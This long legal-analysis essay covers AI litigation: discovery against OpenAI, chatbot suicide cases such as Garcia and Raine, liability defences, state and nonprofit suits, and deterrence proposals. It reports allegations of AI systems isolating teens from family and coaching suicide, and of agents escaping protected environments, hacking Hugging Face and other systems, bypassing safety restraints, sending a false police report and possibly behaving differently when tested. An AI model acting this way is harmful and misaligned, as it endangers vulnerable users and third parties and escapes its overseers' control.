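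A judge has to rely heavily on what a developer says about its own data and tools. In September 2024, OpenAI said it had no efficient way to search its training data. The court therefore had it set up what the parties called a sandbox, a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI shut down some of their searches and that its engineers erased programs and results from one of the machines. By their count, the dispute over evidence has taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. Unlike large publishers, Ruth could not pay for that much litigation.

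### What Musk v. OpenAI made public

What the parties exchange in discovery usually becomes public only if someone files it in court or uses it at trial. The public saw much more of this material in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI because the case went to trial. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable purpose to make money. The evidence at the three-week trial in Oakland included hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and internal meeting notes, according to Tom's Hardware.

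Some documents had come out earlier. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they turned it into a company three months later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified in a deposition about a 52-page memo he had written for board members before they briefly removed Altman in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

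These documents are mostly about money, control and trust because Musk's claims were. His lawyers had little reason to ask for every test of whether OpenAI's models were dangerous, and a judge could have refused such a request as irrelevant. The documents a lawsuit uncovers depend on the plaintiff's grounds for suing.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when the nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury never decided whether the founders had broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) explains. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. The public still learned a great deal from the case,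 but one of the richest people in the world had to pay for it.

### What a plaintiff in a safety case would ask for

A plaintiff who claims that a frontier developer's model is unsafe would want different records, probably starting with the developer's evaluation results. Discovery could give her the tests that the developer left out of its published report, transcripts of what the model did, and emails about which tests to run. A party generally has to hand over only the records it has, so she could not get results for tests that nobody ran. Even a complete set of results would show only how the model behaved under test conditions. A model may act differently in ordinary use, especially if it can recognise a test.

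Reports of incidents in which a model did something harmful or unexpected could show that the company knew about a problem and when it found out, as Fujitsu's log of known errors did in the Horizon case. But there may be no report if the company missed the incident, and the company may be able to withhold one if it asked its lawyers to investigate. Requests for legal advice are privileged, and courts usually protect documents that a party prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026, Stein reversed a ruling by Wang and let OpenAI withhold messages with its lawyers about its deletion of two collections of books, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. Privilege does not cover the facts, though, so a plaintiff could still ask an engineer what the model had done.

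A developer may use a new model inside the company before releasing it, for example to write code or run experiments. The logs of this internal use may be the only evidence of how the model behaves in practice. Rare events are hard to find in these logs. Suppose the model tries to get around a security restriction once in every million sessions. A random sample of 20 million sessions would contain about twenty attempts, though experts would still have to recognize them. If the model tries only once in every 100 million sessions, there is about an 82% chance that the sample contains no attempts. The developer also can't produce logs it deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

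Discovery is well suited to showing who knew what before a company released a model. The records would include risk assessments, minutes of meetings and messages from staff who objected, and witnesses have to answer questions about conversations that nobody wrote down. But this evidence can't settle whether the model was safe, because managers may have ignored a warning that turned out to be wrong, or followed a careful process and still released a dangerous model. The prospect of discovery may also lead employees to put fewer doubts in writing, and companies to avoid tests whose results could be used against them.

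A court cannot make a developer reveal what the developer does not know, and this includes some of what the plaintiff needs. Developers train their models on data instead of writing each rule, so they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer or list everything it can do. A judge would also learn little from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

Experts could fill part of this gap, because the federal rules allow a plaintiff to test an opponent's software as well as read about it. A judge could order a sandbox like the one for OpenAI's training data, where the plaintiff's experts could run tests, perhaps on a model the company had not released. They might discover things the developer had never noticed. The developer would object that giving outsiders access could expose its most valuable secrets to theft. The tests would also need a lot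 of computing power and experts who do not work for a frontier developer.

### How much the public learns

Some people value lawsuits mainly for the information they reveal. Bloch-Wehba found that people who challenge government algorithms want to know how the government reached its decisions as much as they want to change them. Through litigation, the Idaho families and the subpostmasters both found faults that the other side had not disclosed. Musk's case suggests that a lawsuit can inform the public even if the plaintiff loses.

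Discovery is designed to inform the parties, and a judge can stop them from sharing what they learn. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through discovery in a case against it. The New York Times's lawyers have likewise seen evidence about ChatGPT that a protective order keeps out of the newspaper.

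Filing a document in court does not always make it public either. The public generally has a right to see what a judge relies on, but judges can seal documents or allow redactions. The public version of the publishers' sanctions motion blacks out much of what Monaco said about OpenAI's searches, and his deposition is largely redacted too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial, and the public version of its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is also redacted.

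A settlement can keep evidence secret permanently. If Ruth's insurer paid her to settle, it could require her to stay silent, and the protective order would probably make her lawyers return or destroy its documents. Another patient with the same complaint would have to start again. Class action settlements are more open because a judge must approve them. That is why the public knows that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for training on pirated books (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). But that settlement also meant that the rest of the evidence would not come out at trial. A few states limit such secrecy. Florida, for example, forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard.

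Disclosure is therefore a good argument for lawsuits that reach trial, but most do not. Sealed evidence can still help the plaintiff win, and a judge can describe it in a public ruling. Evidence from one case can also help plaintiffs in another. Parts of Brockman's journal became public in Musk's case about two months before Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to the copyright plaintiffs. The greatest risk is that lawyers find evidence of a serious danger and the protective order forbids them to tell a regulator. A judge can prevent this by writing an exception into the order at the start, before anyone knows what the documents contain.

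## Liability of private developers and deployers for harm already done

Evidence from discovery is useful to a plaintiff only if the law gives her a claim. People injured by a company's AI system usually can't rely on constitutional rights, so they sue under the ordinary law that governs car makers, employers and insurers. That law includes contract, product liability, and negligence, which covers injuries caused by carelessness. Consumer protection statutes forbid businesses to deceive their customers, and discrimination statutes forbid unequal treatment in areas such as hiring. A few states have also created duties specifically for AI developers.

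Negligence and product liability belong to tort law, which American judges have mostly developed themselves, state by state. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). This duty does not depend on a contract, so a frontier developer can owe it to people who have never used its models.

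### Negligence and design defects

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the defendant had a legal duty to guard against this kind of harm.
2. Breach: it failed to take reasonable care.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened without that failure, and was a foreseeable result of it.
4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Suppose Tom, who is 15, spends months talking to a chatbot that plays a fictional character. He tells it that he feels hopeless, and it encourages him to keep talking to it instead of to his family. He then kills himself, and his parents sue the company that offers the chatbot. They can argue that the company owed Tom a duty of care because it offered the chatbot to teenagers and knew that some of them became dangerously attached to it.

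Whether the company breached that duty depends on what else it could have done. Judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Juries rarely have exact figures for either, but if alerting parents to such conversations would have cost $3 million a year and prevented one death a year, the company should have done so under this formula, since US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

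Causation is harder to prove. Tom's parents have to show that he would probably have lived if the company had taken the precaution. If he was depressed before he downloaded the app, the company will argue that he might have died anyway.

In a design defect claim, the jury considers the product more than the company's conduct. California plaintiffs can prove a defect in two ways. They can show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way helps Tom's parents because the company has most of the evidence about those benefits and risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as the same chatbot with a working age check. His parents could also claim that the company failed to warn them,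 if they would have acted on a warning.

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a "product." When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, courts had issued few rulings on software, and most seemed to think software was a product only if it was part of a physical object.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on a chatbot death reached the opposite result. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents noticed he was withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

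In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims proceed. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's account was true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death of Garcia's son, Sewell.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, but Conway's answer depended on what each complaint was about. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so Garcia could not bring a product liability claim over the content of the conversations. But Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about these design choices. She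 relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver. Plaintiffs have also won verdicts against social media companies by focusing on design.

The distinction is less clear for a chatbot than for a ride-hailing app. An age check is plainly a design feature. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says comes from how the developer trained the model, but the user experiences it only as words. Conway did not have to decide whether such a tendency is a design feature.

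Her ruling on Google matters more to frontier developers that supply models to other businesses. Character.AI's founders had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that the founders had built Character.AI's model at Google and that Google later supplied the computing power it needed. Conway held that these facts, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product, and the integration made the product defective and harmful.

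Ruth could make a similar argument against the frontier developer whose model her insurer used. Her case would be much stronger if the developer's engineers had helped build the system that cut her care than if the insurer had bought the same access as any other customer.

Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. Garcia had to show that Google actually knew about the defect, and she pointed to research by Google's staff on the dangers of its models. Safety research can therefore make a company easier to sue, although a company that did none would look careless.

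The case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it and several similar cases, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the court filings, according to Fortune (2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope." But Garcia's case against Google survived a motion to dismiss, the stage at which Ruth's frontier developer left the case.

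### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they brought design defect and failure-to-warn claims under both product liability and negligence, a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, and two claims based on Adam's death.

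OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the Raines had quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

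Either side can use the hundred referrals as evidence. They show that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected that Adam was in danger and still let the conversation continue. A jury would have to read the whole record to decide between these accounts.

Other families brought similar cases. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 of these cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, such as what OpenAI knew about its model, while each family keeps its own case. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). More than fifteen months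 after the Raines sued, no jury had decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

Some newer cases may be stronger on causation. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) who represent the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. They say ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. OpenAI could not easily argue that he was already ill, but it might argue that nothing in such conversations warned of a suicide, which would make his death harder to foresee than Adam's.

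### Defences

AI companies have several other ways to defend such cases, and some would end a case before anyone examined the model.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared Character.AI to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how words strung together by a language model express anyone's ideas. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

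Free speech advocates objected. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result unfortunate. They have a point, because people read chatbots' answers for the ideas in them, and a reader's interest in an idea does not obviously depend on who or what wrote it. But treating the output as speech would not defeat every claim. People can already sue over fraudulent or defamatory speech, and a rule requiring age checks does not suppress any particular idea. The free speech defence would be strongest against a claim that a chatbot should never have discussed a subject.

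Section 230 looks like a weaker defense, because it shields websites from liability for information that somebody else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. A developer might invoke it when a chatbot merely quotes another website, but the statute does not protect anyone who helped create the content, even partly.

A third defence is that a person's own decision caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, except where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway accepted that nobody had custody of Sewell but still found a duty, because the companies had allegedly released an app they knew was risky and were able to control that risk.

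Crimes against other people raise the same problem. Survivors of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and relatives of its victims have sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of these cases, arguing that it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In three others, it argued that it was not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT was not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow replied that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

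Courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that frontier developers publicly acknowledge that people may seriously misuse their models, which makes it hard for them to claim later that the misuse was unforeseeable. But warning that someone may use a model to plan an attack is different from knowing that a particular user will. Some courts have also protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

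A company's knowledge of risks can also differ by type of harm. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal case against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while the California state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that OpenAI might have known about different risks for self-harm and for harm to others, which affects whether it should have warned people.

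Contract terms are the last of these defences. AI companies' terms of use often require customers to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, forbid class actions, and cap what the company pays. OpenAI also argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms, which barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. Such terms work best against adult customers who have lost money. Minors can usually cancel contracts they have made, courts are reluctant to let companies use contracts to avoid liability for serious injuries, and a bystander attacked by a chatbot's user has not agreed to the terms.

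### The attorneys general

State governments avoid several of these problems. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states shared lawyers and that large parts of their complaints were identical. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

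They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe when it knew they were not. They say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and imitated human emotion to keep people using it. As evidence of deception, they cite the company's age ratings and a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it broke. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

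This approach makes causation less important. The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, but a state can usually win penalties by proving that a company made misleading claims to consumers, without showing who was harmed. A state also hasn't agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, so OpenAI can't easily force it into arbitration. The states still have to show that particular statements were misleading, and OpenAI may argue that a general promise to take safety seriously is too vague to be false.

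The states also sued over the behaviour of AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse," according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing else comparable to the July incident. It also pointed to its protections for children, which it had strengthened in August while earlier cases were pending.

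The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A statute about misleading consumers is an awkward basis for that demand, because the demand concerns future harm.

Hugging Face itself would have had a more ordinary claim. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a model that produces a computer worm during testing and lets it escape, causing damage around the world. They thought the developer could be liable in negligence for failing to contain it. Unlike most victims of AI misuse, a company in Hugging Face's position knows who hacked it and can calculate its losses.

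### Hiring software and discrimination

Companies that use AI to make decisions about people face different claims. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

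American discrimination law generally lets a plaintiff argue either that an employer treated her worse on purpose or that a practice had a disparate impact, meaning that it seemed neutral but put one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Disparate impact claims suit cases about software because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. If a program recommends 40% of applicants under 40 but only 20% of equally qualified older applicants, that gap is strong evidence of disparate impact.

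Workday had never been Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that it could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let its software do part of their job by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort candidates by its own criteria. If only employers could be liable, they could delegate decisions to a supplier that the law did not cover. The EU's judges worried about a similar gap when they ruled on credit scores in *SCHUFA*.

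In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who chose to join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, but she did not accept the number of possible victims as a reason to refuse. She did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. A frontier developer that only supplies a general-purpose model looks more like a spreadsheet maker, but one that sells a finished recruiting agent that rejects people looks more like Workday.

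### UnitedHealth and the promise of human review

The case most like Ruth's concerns UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. It used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Families sued in 2023, saying that UnitedHealth let the program override the patients' doctors and cut off care too early. They said that about 90% of appeals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says it used the program as a guide and did not base coverage decisions on it.

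The 90% figure is probably higher than the program's overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the two figures together show why an insurer might profit from a bad system. If the insurer wrongly refused 1,000 people and only two appealed, it would save money on the other 998 even if it lost both appeals.

The patients had private plans funded by Medicare, the federal programme for older people. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because the federal Medicare statute overrides most state law on how these insurers decide on coverage. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had said in its documents that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so he could examine whether it had kept that promise without deciding what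 Medicare should cover.

A contract claim is therefore useful even where there is little law on AI. But a company can easily avoid such claims in future. An insurer, for example, can rewrite its documents to say that software may make the decision. Ruth's lawyers would need to check her policy for any promise about who decides.

### Who can enforce the new safety statutes

California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but neither law gives injured people a general right to sue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on these risks can sue if their employer punishes them for raising concerns.

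New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and only the state's attorney general may enforce them. The pending bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

These sums are too small to matter much to a large frontier developer, but the statutes could help plaintiffs indirectly. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and they also give weight to industry standards. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in its published plan, and the model then caused the kind of harm the test was meant to catch, an injured person could cite the broken promise as evidence of negligence.

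California has been more generous to people harmed by companion chatbots. Under SB 243, also in force since January 2026, someone injured by a violation of its safety rules can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Another statute, AB 316, prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or a defect.

### Whether liability can deter a catastrophe

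Damages compensate victims, but many scholars value them mainly because the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law can adapt to new technology faster than a regulator that has to keep rewriting its rules. Tort law is also harder for industry to influence, because many judges in different states apply it. A company that has met every regulation can still be liable if it ignored an obvious danger, so it has a reason to do more than the regulations require.

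*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* takes the opposite view. It warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in ways nobody intended, and it prefers a national standard from Congress. This is a reasonable argument for better rules, but until they exist, someone still has to decide who pays for Tom's death, even if the decision is to leave the loss with his parents.

The deterrence argument for liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion plans to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $1.75 trillion, so its own expected cost is at most $1.75 billion, or 17.5% of the total.

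Now suppose that the developer could halve the risk by spending $2 billion on safety. Society would avoid $5 billion of expected harm, so the precaution is worthwhile. But the developer would save only $875 million in expected liability, so it would lose money by taking the precaution. Even these figures are optimistic, since the company's shares would probably collapse after such a disaster, leaving less money to pay the victims. Its managers would have other reasons to avoid a disaster, such as their own survival, but the threat of damages would add less incentive than it should.

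In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making the developer pay for the uncovered risk in advance, when its model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages to compensation. These damages normally punish malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would allow them without either, because their purpose would be to make the developer bear the cost of the risk it took.

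In the example, $8.25 billion of the expected cost is uncovered. Suppose the same weakness in the model has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that the developer can pay for. Punitive damages of $82.5 billion after such an accident would add the missing $8.25 billion to the developer's expected cost. The $2 billion precaution would then be worth taking.

The proposal would need large changes in the law. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be 825 times that amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and doubling that estimate would add tens of billions of dollars to the award. Most importantly, the method works only if a survivable accident of the right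 kind is likely to happen before a catastrophe. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, the court would have no earlier case in which to impose the damages.

Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier development might conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to extend the list and usually stop applying the rule once a dangerous object has left the company's control. A developer arguably keeps control of a model it runs on its own servers, but it gives up control if it publishes the weights. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed something close to strict liability. It would have made developers pay for injuries to non-users when the AI did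 something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a person did it. Strict liability makes it easier to win damages, but it does not raise the $1.75 trillion limit.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer might demand safety tests before covering a model, which could make the developer more careful even though no insurer could pay $10 trillion. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation, which can require precautions regardless of how much the developer could pay after harm occurs.

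### Trading liability for certified safety

Some legislators have considered reducing liability in return for safer conduct. California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed to shield developers from liability claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. Developers would know what they had to do before anyone was hurt, instead of learning afterward from a jury what "reasonable care" had required. If the standards were demanding, developers might take precautions that the threat of a lawsuit would not have led them to take.

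How well this works then depends on the standards and on whoever checks that companies meet them. The AI Frontiers article describes a shortage of qualified independent auditors and raises the concern that companies would focus on paperwork at the expense of safety. Certifiers that compete for developers' business would also have a reason to be lenient. If Character.AI had held such a certificate, Garcia might have lost her claim without a chance to show that the standards failed to address the danger to her son.

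The exchange also removes liability where it works best. A developer can afford to compensate families like the Raines, so the threat of damages gives it a reason to prevent such deaths. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the shield would remove the $1.75 billion of expected cost that the developer still bears, and the certifier would have to replace that incentive as well as supply the missing $8.25 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about letting regulatory compliance rule out liability. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, so a developer can use a good certificate as evidence and the victim can still argue that it was not enough.

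## Suits to stop harm that has not yet happened

Damages are useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay or to sue, so some plaintiffs want judges to act beforehand. Courts routinely do this on a small scale. If a neighbour hired a crew to cut down an old oak in a homeowner's garden, a judge could forbid it the same afternoon, because the threat is clear and money would not bring back the tree. A halt to AI development is much harder to obtain because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, a halt would be extremely expensive, and the people asking for it have usually not been harmed.

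### The case against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the requested order would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

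They are suing under the UCL. Its ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs enforce most other laws, including some that give them no right to sue directly. A judge can also forbid a practice that a company only "proposes" to engage in, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for it to start. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the UCL, and these four have not asked for any.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

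- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most or all intellectual tasks;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Criminal hacking statutes mostly punish people who knowingly break in, but the plaintiffs say the AI agents acted without human intervention. No California statute prohibits companies from developing AGI. The plaintiffs therefore also rely on public nuisance, an old legal ground that covers conduct harmful to a whole community. California's definition includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. The plaintiffs say the companies do both because their models endanger public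 health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

Public nuisance claims have succeeded against product makers in California. Courts there held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids, partly because almost any harmful product might then count as a nuisance.

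### Allegations and evidence

The plaintiffs say that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. They say AI agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

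No court has made findings about any of these incidents. However, Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI has said its models bypassed safety restraints, including in the July hack of Hugging Face. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, and that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

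As evidence of the larger danger, the plaintiffs mostly quote the defendants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction," and Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

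A plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements as evidence against it. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger a fantasy, but they are weak evidence of how large it is. Altman spoke months before OpenAI existed. Amodei gave no date, and the future can go very badly without anyone dying. Companies warn investors of remote risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning doesn't show that it expects a catastrophe. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds the evidence that AI systems have circumvented safety controls credible but calls the claims about existential threats speculative.

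The day after the plaintiffs sued, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the companies had until at least 12 December.

### Standing and diverted resources

Two months earlier, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue before a disaster happened. Standing may be one of the easier obstacles to overcome in California, although it looks like the most obvious one because everyone on Earth faces the same risk.

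A private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association sued Aetna, a health insurer, alleging that it punished doctors who referred patients outside its network. Aetna had taken nothing from the association, but the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that this staff time could count as a loss of money or property. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, and it must have spent the resources to counter a threat to that mission. Money spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

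The four nonprofits follow this ruling closely when they say that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. They will need records to show this, such as records of staff hours moved between projects. The companies may reply that a group set up to warn people about AI has not diverted anything by doing so. That objection is weaker against Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other causes, and one plaintiff with standing is normally enough for a claim to proceed.

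These diverted resources would probably not be enough for standing in a federal court, where the abortion-drug ruling applies. The companies might therefore want to move the case there, but four of the five have their headquarters in California. Defendants generally can't move a case to federal court merely because the parties come from different states if any defendant is at home in the state where the plaintiffs sued. The companies would have to show that the case depends on a question of federal law. Even then, a federal judge who found no standing would normally have to send the case back rather than end it. OpenAI faced a similar problem in Florida, where a federal judge returned the state's consumer-protection suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

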